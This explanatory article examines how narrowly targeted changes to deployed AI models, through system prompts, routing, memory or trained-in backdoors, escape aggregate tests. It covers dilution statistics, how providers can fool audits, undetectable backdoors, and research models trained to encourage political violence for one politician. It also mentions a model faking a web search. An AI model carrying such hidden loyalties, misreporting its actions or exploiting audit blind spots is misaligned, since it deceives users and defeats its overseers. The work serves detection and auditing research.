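# Narrowly targeted behavior changes that escape aggregate evaluation of AI models

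## How one deployed model can behave differently for different users

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which is a neural network that produces text, and the software around it. The network's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are normally the same for everyone who uses a given version, but their answers can differ. Before the network starts on a reply, the provider's software looks up facts about the user, adds instructions the user never typed and picks which model will answer. Afterwards, more software may screen the result. Configuration means everything besides the weights that shapes an answer.

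A targeted change alters a deployed model's behavior only for some users, accounts, topics, regions or times. Its slice is the set of requests it affects. Its activation condition is what must be true of a request, user or moment for the changed behavior to appear. For example, a rule that shortens answers for accounts in one small country after midnight has a two-part activation condition and a tiny slice. Most targeted changes are harmless and many are useful. But people mostly judge models by aggregate evaluation, which averages results over a broad set of test questions or over all of a model's traffic, and that average can stay the same even when the answers in one slice change completely.

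OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, describes the model and "not the entire product". Memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement also shape what a user experiences, so understanding how two people could get different answers from one model requires looking at the product.

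### The path of a request

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT whether her home router has a known security hole. Her question passes through roughly the following stages, though the order varies by provider and some stages run in parallel.

The software first looks up the user's account, including her plan, her country, any workspace she belongs to, and whatever the company has inferred about her, such as her age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may look at the general topics she talks about, the times of day she uses the product and how long her account has existed, and it can move an account into the teenage version even after years of adult use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal. Her past usage can therefore help determine which protections apply to her current conversation.

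A model's behavior can also depend on an account's permissions. Through Daybreak, OpenAI's approval scheme for security professionals, the same model refuses less for some customers than for others. To get reduced refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, an organization needs approval at the higher of two tiers, an administrator has to enable access for the user or project, and the request has to be sent with Daybreak switched on, since it is off by default. A user without this access gets the standard safeguards, while a tester at an approved firm may get a fuller answer to the same question from the same weights.

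A feature flag is a switch that turns a setting on for chosen accounts, or for a chosen share of traffic, without a new software release. To select a share of traffic, engineers commonly compute a number from each account's identifier and turn the setting on below some cutoff, so that an account keeps the same setting from one visit to the next. Companies use feature flags for gradual launches. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company released its 2026 memory system first to paying Plus and Pro users in the United States, with other countries and cheaper plans to follow over some weeks. In the meantime, Plus subscribers in Lyon and Boston used different software under the same product name.

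Then the software assembles the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. A conditional rule, an instruction or piece of code that alters the answer only when an activation condition holds, fits naturally here. The rule can appear in everyone's system prompt as a sentence of the form "if the user asks about X, do Y", but then any user who gets the model to reveal the prompt can read it. Code can instead insert the sentence only for the targeted accounts, so other users can't detect it by extracting their own prompts. Either version can strongly influence the answer, because OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by authority and to follow the higher-ranking one when they conflict.

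The memory store holds saved facts or summaries about a user that the software adds to later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, mostly written when a user asked. Since April 2025, a background process has also written memories from past chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the source material can include files and connected Gmail messages, depending on the user's plan and region.

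OpenAI demonstrated the effect of memory by asking ChatGPT, with and without it, what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a generic checklist, while with memory it named the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommended a particular trigger by product code. This is a paired test, which compares the answers to the same request under two conditions that differ in one respect. Users may see a list of sources below a personalized answer, but OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT still makes some limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

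Which model answers a ChatGPT user depends partly on the user's plan. On the free plan and the cheap Go plan, OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Luna for both quick answers and the harder-thinking option, while higher plans give access to GPT-6 models. Administrators of business workspaces have controls over automatic routing. The choice of model can also depend on what the user writes. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). These arrangements also change over time. According to Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, automatic switching from quick answers to a slower reasoning mode ended in Plus and Pro chats on September 14, 2026.

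Classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of risk, may intervene before or during the reply. A question about router vulnerabilities, for example, could trigger one. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handled such requests in April 2026. A suspicious request went to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cybersecurity, and repeated flags could send all of the account's requests there. For the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends, including requests about neither subject. The activation condition is the user's recent history, so someone who tested the system from a new account and asked only about other subjects would not trigger these checks.

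A model writes its answer piece by piece, with some randomness in the choice of words, so two identical requests seldom get identical replies. The noise floor is how much the answers differ when the same request is repeated with nothing changed. Comparing answers can reveal a small targeted change only if its effect stands out from this noise. Engineers can also intervene while the model is generating an answer, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal activity (a steering vector) or by loading a small set of extra weights. Anthropic listed both as possible methods for a silent safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5. The model's own weights may also hold a behavior that appears only under narrow conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes test models that were given such a behavior.

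The last stage is the output filter, which can withhold a finished or partial answer and show a notice instead. In OpenAI's products, the notice reads "This content can't be shown". A filter could also delete a sentence and show the rest, and the reader wouldn't see that anything was missing unless the provider marked the deletion.

### How the delivery routes compare

Someone could change the answers for one slice at several of these stages. The table compares the stages by who can make the change, how fast someone can undo it and what traces it leaves.

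| Route | Who can make the change | How fast someone can undo it | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user settings | The user, a workspace administrator or the provider's staff | By the next request, in many cases | Account settings and approval records |
| Memory | The user, the background process that writes memories, or staff with access to the store | Deletion can take time to spread through the system | An incomplete summary and source list; possibly logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days |
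| Conditional rules | Staff who can edit system prompts or the code that assembles them | Quickly, with no retraining | The company's internal change history, if it keeps one |
| Routing | Staff who run the classifiers and the router; administrators in part | Quickly for staff; a flagged user may have to wait | A notice and a model name in the logs, where the provider supplies them |
| Behavior trained into the weights | Anyone who can alter the training data, the training process or the weight files | Slowly: retraining, or a return to an older version | Training data and logs; nothing in the weights that a person can simply read |

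Routing is not always hidden from users. Vaughan found that Codex showed users a notice when it rerouted a request, and that the model field in the response logs recorded the switch. But OpenAI had to add both of these signs. Without them, an outsider could only try to detect rerouting from the quality of the answer.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that changes applied at answer time are far easier to hide than changes to what a company trains its model to do. They can be added and removed quickly, and they can target a demographic group or one person. This seems right about hiding changes from outsiders. It is less clear for colleagues inside the company, who can read a conditional rule in text or code but would have to find a trained-in behavior among billions of numbers. A cautious insider might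 therefore choose training even though it is slower. Trained-in behavior also remains when someone copies the model's weights to another system, whereas a line in a system prompt isn't copied with them.

### What standard tests and usage figures measure

In a standard evaluation, a script sends the model a fixed list of questions with correct answers or grading rules, usually through the programming interface that developers use or from a blank account. Another program grades the replies and produces an average score. This is a simple black-box audit, a test that relies only on the model's inputs and outputs. It tests the model's weights under whatever configuration applies to the tester. These requests normally carry no personal memories, long account history or system prompt from the consumer app, so a targeted change that depends on any of those would not appear. The access key also identifies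 the tester's organization, which could serve as another activation condition.

OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026, try to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples. OpenAI plots compliance by section of the Spec, which should reveal a general decline in honesty, for example. It also runs narrower assessments of particular safety areas, flattery, style and capabilities. These divide behavior by subject, and OpenAI does not name the user's identity as one of the dimensions.

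Tests of personalization come closer to detecting differences between users, since they have to give the model a user to remember, but the published results are still averages. According to OpenAI figures in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. About one recall test in six still failed, and the score does not show whether those failures were spread evenly across users or concentrated among a few kinds of users.

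Usage statistics cover the real traffic that test suites leave out. Companies count requests, collect ratings and complaints, and run A/B tests. In an A/B test, they split users at random into two groups, give each group a different version and compare the group averages. OpenAI wrote in its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant that problems of tone and relevance "don't always show up in benchmarks", and that the update reflected user feedback instead. But an A/B test only measures the effect of the difference between the two versions. If both versions contain the same conditional rule, it affects both groups about equally, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

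Ratings and complaints depend on a user noticing something, but each user sees only her own answer, not the one someone else would have got. If the woman in Lyon reads a confident recommendation for one brand of router, she has no particular reason to press thumbs-down. Complaints work better when people have a baseline for comparison. Turley's explanation of the routing test in 2025 came after strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, many of whom presumably knew its manner well enough to notice the difference.

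### Ordinary variation, undisclosed change and accident

Much of the variation in a deployed model's behavior is what users want or what the law requires. Users choose a language and a tone, and they expect a product to treat a thirteen-year-old differently from an adult. Staged rollouts let engineers catch a bad update before it reaches everyone. Whether a difference is suspect depends partly on what varies and partly on whether the affected person can find out about it.

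In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits that customization, personalization and localization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, which covers overridable defaults such as style, except for legal compliance. OpenAI explains in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that regional versions may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. Where the law forces an omission, each response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. Semafor reported a similar plan for the global ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. It would follow local law and inform users when a restriction applied. Under these rules, a government can narrow the answers given in its territory, but the notice keeps users from being unaware of it.

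Some of these differences are disclosed more prominently than others. An adult whom the age system moves to the teenage version gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. During the 2025 routing test, users were told which model was active if they asked. A help page describes the safety uses of context that continue after a user turns memory off. Forethought wants companies to disclose conditional interventions prominently, and complains that they have not clearly pledged to avoid hidden ones. OpenAI goes some way towards such a pledge by saying it will never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. That promise covers only system messages, which are one of several ways to deliver such an intervention, and only OpenAI's own products, not those that other developers build on its models.

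Whether a targeted behavior was intended is a separate question from whether it was disclosed, and outputs are poor evidence of intent. A classifier that mistakes a defender's question for an attacker's produces a targeted change that nobody wanted. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that in July 2025 users found that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, and that xAI described the behavior as unintended. A mistaken condition and a planted one can produce identical transcripts, so telling them apart requires records of who changed what and why.

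### Why insiders' access worries some writers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the political version of this concern. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others, such as soldiers and officials, can refuse. If AI systems take over their work, there could be no one left to refuse, and a few insiders at an AI developer might be able to make widely used systems serve them.

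In the later literature, a secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a person or organization, called the principal. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A secret loyalty triggered by only a narrow range of situations is a targeted change in the weights. The associated conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argues that market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its published rules, but that secret loyalties require technical defenses because their makers design them to escape that scrutiny.

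Most of this writing is about training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines integrity in practice as ensuring that no one can make unauthorized or secret edits to model weights, training data or training infrastructure. Adding a line to a system prompt would change none of these. Forethought worries about this kind of change because, once a company has built the tools to alter answers for a chosen group, perhaps for good safety reasons, a government could press it to use them for something else, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

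## Statistical and theoretical reasons why narrow changes go unseen

An average over all of a model's traffic combines the few requests that a targeted change affects with a much larger number that it leaves alone. Let s be the slice's share of requests, and let the model succeed at rate a outside the slice and rate b inside it. The overall success rate is then (1 − s) × a + s × b. Suppose a targeted change moves b to a new value b′ and nothing else changes. Subtracting the old average from the new one cancels everything outside the slice and leaves the dilution formula:

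shift in the average = s × (b′ − b)

So the average moves by the slice's share of requests times the shift inside the slice.

Engineers who run A/B tests use this formula routinely, because many new features affect only the users who trigger them. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to estimate the effect among the users who triggered the feature and then multiply it by their share of all users. Measuring everyone at once works less well because, as *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains, the unaffected users dilute the effect and add variance. The engineers can pick out the affected users in their logs because they wrote the trigger, but someone looking for an undisclosed targeted change doesn't know who is affected and usually has only the diluted figure.

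### A worked example

Anthropic expected a silent restriction in Claude Fable 5 to affect 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that the model's success rate halves from 80% to 40% on this traffic and stays at 80% on the rest. The average across all traffic falls by 0.0003 × 40 = 0.012 percentage points, from 80% to 79.988%. A company that reports scores to one decimal place would publish 80.0% both before and after the change.

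How many answers would someone have to grade to notice? For two random samples of pass-or-fail results, one from before the change and one from after, the standard approximation for the size of each sample is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real shift at 80% (the power). The square brackets hold the variance, which is how much pass-or-fail results scatter by chance. For success rates of 80% and 79.988%, n is about 174 million requests per arm, as statisticians call each of the two samples. A tester who worked entirely inside the slice would be comparing 80% with 40%, and would need about 20 per arm.

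A random sample of 174 million requests contains about 52,000 from the slice. Twenty would be enough if they were tested on their own, but comparing averages over the whole sample also includes the random variation in all the other requests, which makes the change harder to detect. The required sample grows with the square of the dilution, so a slice one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many requests. The table repeats the calculation for other slices, with the same fall from 80% to 40%.

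| Slice's share of traffic | Fall in the average (percentage points) | Random requests for a 95% chance of at least one from the slice | Requests per arm to see the fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 29 | about 1,700 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 299 | about 158,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | about 3,000 | about 16 million |
| 0.03% | 0.012 | about 10,000 | about 174 million |
| 0.001% | 0.0004 | about 300,000 | about 157 billion |

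Paired tests help somewhat because they remove the variation that comes from the choice of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful. But even a tenfold reduction in sample size would leave 17 million requests per arm to grade.

A large provider has that much traffic, but its averages also change for other reasons. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic for OpenAI. For many of them, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation. A fall of 0.012 points would therefore be hard to attribute to a particular cause, even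 with a sample large enough to measure it.

### The chance of meeting the slice at all

Hitting the slice once is much easier than seeing it in the average. If a share p of requests falls in the slice, one random request misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.03%, this reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. A handy shortcut is that a 95% chance takes about 3/p requests.

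The same shortcut shows which failure rates a clean result rules out. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the example of Qwen3-8B, a small open model given extra training to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model fails when it writes a plain comparison whose running time can leak information. Two thousand attempts per model typically turned up no failure, but with 95% confidence, that rules out only failure rates above about 0.15%. The slice in the worked example is one-fifth that size, and 2,000 random requests would have only a 45% chance of including even one from it. Measuring the failure rates of the original and retrained models took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

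One hit is also a low standard of evidence. Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misalignment in ChatGPT above a certain rate. They relied on their audit to notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one. With about 700,000 sampled items of traffic, this gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%. A new kind occurring at that rate would appear in the sample 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

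By this standard, the 0.03% slice looks easy to detect, since a sample of that size would include about 210 requests from it. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. Even the 0.03% slice is easy to detect only if requests are independent, the sample can include the affected ones, and reviewers recognize a problem when they see it, and a targeted change can violate any of these conditions.

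### Clustered accounts, blank profiles and unrecognized hits

Real requests come in clusters, because each account sends many of them. Anthropic estimated that the affected traffic for Fable 5 would come from fewer than 0.1% of organizations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If one organization in a thousand is affected, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3,000 organizations for a 95% chance of including one, and more if the share is smaller. If the auditor instead collects 10,000 requests from 100 volunteer organizations, the chance that any of them is affected is under 10%, and collecting more requests from the same organizations can't raise it. But if the affected organizations send average amounts of traffic, about 30% of their requests must fall in the slice (0.03% divided by 0.1%), so a few tests inside any one of them would probably hit it. It is therefore usually better to spread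 tests across many accounts than to run many tests on a few.

Clustering also makes ordinary error bars too narrow. If an auditor takes m requests from each account, and results within an account have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent requests. With 100 requests per account and a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 10,000 requests gives about as precise an average as 920 independent ones.

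This fault is also common in evaluations that don't involve accounts. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) to warn that standard errors can more than triple once an analysis accounts for repeated sampling of the same question. If the standard error triples, the evaluation needs nine times as much data for the same precision. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Achieving the reported precision would take roughly three to six times as much data.

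In the hit formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, p is the chance that one of the auditor's own requests meets the activation condition. It equals the slice's share of real traffic only if the auditor samples real traffic. If the condition requires memories or account history, p is zero for a blank test account, and no number of requests from that account will activate the behavior. In Lamerton and Roger's automated audits of their secretly loyal test models, the auditing conversations never activated the planted behavior.

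Samples of real traffic have gaps too. The ChatGPT data in Williams and colleagues' study exclude temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A change that affected only business customers would therefore not appear in any of the 700,000 samples.

Before a release, the same team replays old conversations with the new model, but the replay can miss behavior that depends on the live product. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but the real rate was 35.2. The team traced most of its largest errors, probably including this one, to differences between the replay software and the live product. The replay would presumably also miss a conditional rule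 that exists only in the live product.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, choosing each question based on previous answers does no better than random sampling. It considers models whose behavior depends on a hidden context that is rare in testing and common for some users. When the number of tests times the share of tests that meet the context is around one or less, black-box tests, adaptive or not, don't provide enough information to determine whether the model is safe. For a share of 0.03%, the product reaches one at about 3,300 tests. Adapting the questions doesn't help when every answer outside the hidden context is normal, because those answers give no clue about where to look next. In practice, a tester with a good guess about what triggers the behavior can do much better than this bound.

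Finally, reviewers have to recognize an affected answer when they see one. If they notice only a fraction r of affected answers, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ, so noticing one in ten raises the number of requests needed from 10,000 to 100,000. In the worked example, 10,000 random answers would include about three from the slice, and about two of those would be failures. The sample would also contain about 2,000 ordinary failures, because the model already fails 20% of the time. Unless the change leaves a distinctive mark, such as an odd refusal or a repeated brand name, reviewers would have no reason to single out those two. Sorting the failures by subgroup might help, but an analyst who tries thousands of subgroups will find some that look bad by chance.

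### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

Testers who see no failures can still measure how close the model came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such measurements from a small evaluation to predict the worst behavior in a large deployment. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, though it would probably look safe in a single test.

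The forecast uses the highest of these probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. The highest scores often lie close to a straight line, as extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts under fairly general conditions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 queries, for example, they can measure how the probability grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, then extrapolate to the top 0.001%, which is one query in a deployment of 100,000.

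In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers' method also forecast fairly well when different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

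These results concern failures that come in degrees, where the riskiest test queries resemble still riskier ones that the test missed. A conditional rule can be all or nothing. If it fires only for accounts in one country, the elicitation probabilities of queries from elsewhere contain no information about it, and extrapolating from them only describes the tail of the unaffected traffic. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't study shifts between the two. Even with the same distribution, a small sample can easily contain no queries that trigger the rule.

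Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyze that second problem in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They split the forecast error (the predicted highest score minus the actual one) into T + C − G, plus a remainder that is small for some kinds of tail. T is random noise, with the same distribution for every model up to a scale factor. C depends on how far the tail curves away from a straight line. G is zero unless the deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of input that the evaluation set happened to lack, and it can only bias the forecast downward.

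They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. This result is less encouraging than those of Jones and colleagues, but it covers only one behavior on prompts from one dataset, and curvature may explain part of the error.

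Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their main experiments, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But the method requires a developer who wants accurate forecasts and has examples of the rare inputs to train on, so it wouldn't help an outsider find a change the developer is hiding.

Importance sampling is an alternative to extrapolation. The tester samples from a source in which failures are common, then weights each result to correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with a second model that produces harmful answers more often. The estimate is correct on average but can be very unstable. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), if the second model seldom produces some of the failures that matter for the original, a few enormous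 weights can dominate the result or the estimate can collapse. Searching over inputs instead of outputs has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets such searches often find no triggering input and then return an estimate of zero. All these methods reduce the number of samples needed to measure failures once a tester has some idea of what they look like or where they occur, but the tester may know neither when a targeted change is undisclosed.

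### Audits that a provider can manipulate

A provider with something to hide can also adapt to the audit, for example by giving a false reason for its behavior. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for an illegal reason and tells them a legal one. The service they consider makes yes-or-no decisions and explains each one. A user can check only that the explanation is true of her and consistent with the decision she got.

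They prove that a dishonest service can always pass this check. For each user, it invents a harmless rule that gives the same decision and explains that rule instead of the real one. Such rules are easy to find because half of all possible harmless rules agree with any given decision. No single explanation can therefore expose the lie. The woman in Lyon would face the same problem if she asked the chatbot why it recommended a certain router.

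An auditor can expose a discriminating service by comparing several of its decisions. If two people match on every legitimate feature and get different decisions, the service must be using something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a discriminating service always has at least one such pair, but in the worst case an auditor has to search every possible input to find it. Such pairs were easier to find in their practical example. They trained 30 small neural networks to judge credit risk from data on 1,000 bank customers, then swapped sensitive features between real profiles. Swapping all four sensitive features changed the decision 4.25% of the time, while swapping only the one for sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time.

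Le Merrer and Trédan say that 99% confidence requires 160 to 2,555 pairs, depending on the feature. But applying the hit formula to their detection rates gives 107 to 1,703 pairs, and their published figures correspond to 99.9% confidence. Either way, a few thousand tests would be enough if the auditor knows which features to swap. Their proof also assumes that the same input always gets the same decision, so an auditor testing a chatbot would have to allow for the noise floor.

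An accurate audit can also become wrong later. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to a model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions but different answers to other questions. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen margin of error for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its recorded answers.

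Random sampling doesn't guarantee this. The audit measures demographic parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. In the counterexample, the auditor samples half the people in one group and estimates the difference accurately. If its model is flexible enough, the company can then change the decisions for the unsampled half of that group, which moves the difference by up to 50 percentage points.

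Their solution is to choose questions whose answers leave the company little room to change the model without contradicting them. To do this, the auditor has to know what family of models the company uses. For a simple family, such as models that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff, relatively few questions can determine the behavior. Yan and Zhang give a method that needs the fewest questions possible in the worst case among methods that don't use randomness, but it is in general too slow to run. They also give a more practical randomized method that needs only somewhat more questions. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that if a family of models is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of decisions on the dataset, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling.

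Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can still widen the gap between two groups after an audit. Suppose reversing any of N decisions would widen the gap, and the auditor can check B people. A company with a fully flexible model can then widen the gap by at least (N − B) / s_max, where s_max is the size of the larger group. For example, suppose there are two groups of 5,000 people, and half of each group gets a favorable decision. The gap is zero and N is 5,000. The company can still create a gap of 80 percentage points after an audit of 1,000 people, and a gap of 20 points after an audit of 4,000. In experiments with real classifiers, which are less flexible than the theory allows, the gaps were smaller, and larger audits reduced them but did not eliminate them.

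The problem is worse when the company supplies the audit data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can construct a sample that looks representative and passes the fairness test even though the full dataset fails it. The paper advises auditors to choose the sample themselves where they can, and finds that a larger sample is the most effective defense.

These theorems are about yes-or-no classifiers, but their assumption of full flexibility is, if anything, more realistic for a chatbot, because a conditional rule could look up the auditor's recorded questions and answer them as before, whatever the network itself can do. The theorems limit what a single audit can certify about later behavior. They are less of an obstacle to an auditor who keeps returning with new random questions, from accounts the provider can't recognize, because she gets new evidence each time,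 though she still has to deal with dilution.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest negative results come from cryptography. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past customers and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key, which lets it sell applicants a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval. Random spot checks miss this because the altered applications almost never occur naturally, so p in the hit formula is practically zero.

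The paper proves two kinds of undetectability. The broader result applies to black-box testing. A malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ, however cleverly they choose what to test. This assumes that the tester has realistic computing power and that digital signatures, the standard technique for proving who sent a message, are secure. An efficient general test for such backdoors would also break the signatures.

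The other result applies even when the tester can inspect everything, including the model's weights and training data. Its proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer and random features, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It does not prove the same for large language models trained in the usual way. So the common claim that backdoors are undetectable in principle is right for black-box tests, but for full inspection it has been proved only for certain models.

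The black-box theorem covers only some targeted changes. It depends on a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, so it applies to changes that an accomplice activates on purpose. A change that affects everyone in Lyon, for example, has to activate on ordinary requests from Lyon, so a tester there can encounter it without knowing a secret trigger. The provider's software could in principle add a secret trigger to chosen users' requests, but then anyone who could read the complete input might notice the trigger.

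A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. One method considered in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to each input. This can work if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, but it fails if the attacker has planned for that amount of noise. Further training is less promising, since the paper shows that its black-box backdoors can survive it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes reduce or remove a backdoor's effect with only black-box access to the model. Whether this is possible depends on the structure of the correct answers, regardless of what the attacker did to the model. The result is an advance for problems with the right mathematical structure, but there is no obvious reason to expect such structure in open-ended questions like which router to buy.

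Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors in language models. The attacker adds training examples that pair triggers with the unwanted response, and the model learns the trigger condition from them. Kaneko argues that if ordinary training can learn the condition from labeled examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same training procedure on their own examples. The defender needs no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient method can learn a condition, poisoning can't install it.

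In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret condition was learnable and stayed at chance when it was hard to learn. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or plants through the randomness of training, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 results.

Kaneko also assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a representative set of labeled inputs, including ones that trigger the backdoor. For a narrow change, getting those examples may be the hardest part. If one request in 3,300 activates the behavior, a defender who needs 100 examples has to look through about 330,000 random requests and recognize every one that activates it. A user who reports a suspicious answer to one of these requests could save the defender most of that work.

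## Experiments with models trained to misbehave only under set conditions

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behavior in a model and seeing whether an auditor finds it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial product can't tell whether there was anything to find, but researchers using a model organism can, because they know what they planted.

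### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger built the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalties. They started from the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly available chat models. The trained models are loyal to a specific politician, whom the paper calls A. When there is evidence that the user holds extreme views and that acting on them would help A, the model encourages the user towards political violence, sabotage or terrorism. In every other conversation it should behave like an ordinary assistant.

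The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations of three kinds. In the positive examples, an extremist wants to help politician A and the model encourages him. In one kind of negative example, the conversation looks similar but the user isn't an extremist, and the model refuses. In the other, an extremist wants to help a different politician, and the model again refuses. The negative examples teach the model to encourage only extremists who want to help A.

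The researchers then tested the models on new conversations, which a different AI system wrote so that they wouldn't just resemble the training data. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, at all three model sizes. The models behaved normally at least 97.5% of the time when the conversation involved the target politician but the user wasn't an extremist, and at least 99% of the time when the user was an extremist but the conversation involved a different politician.

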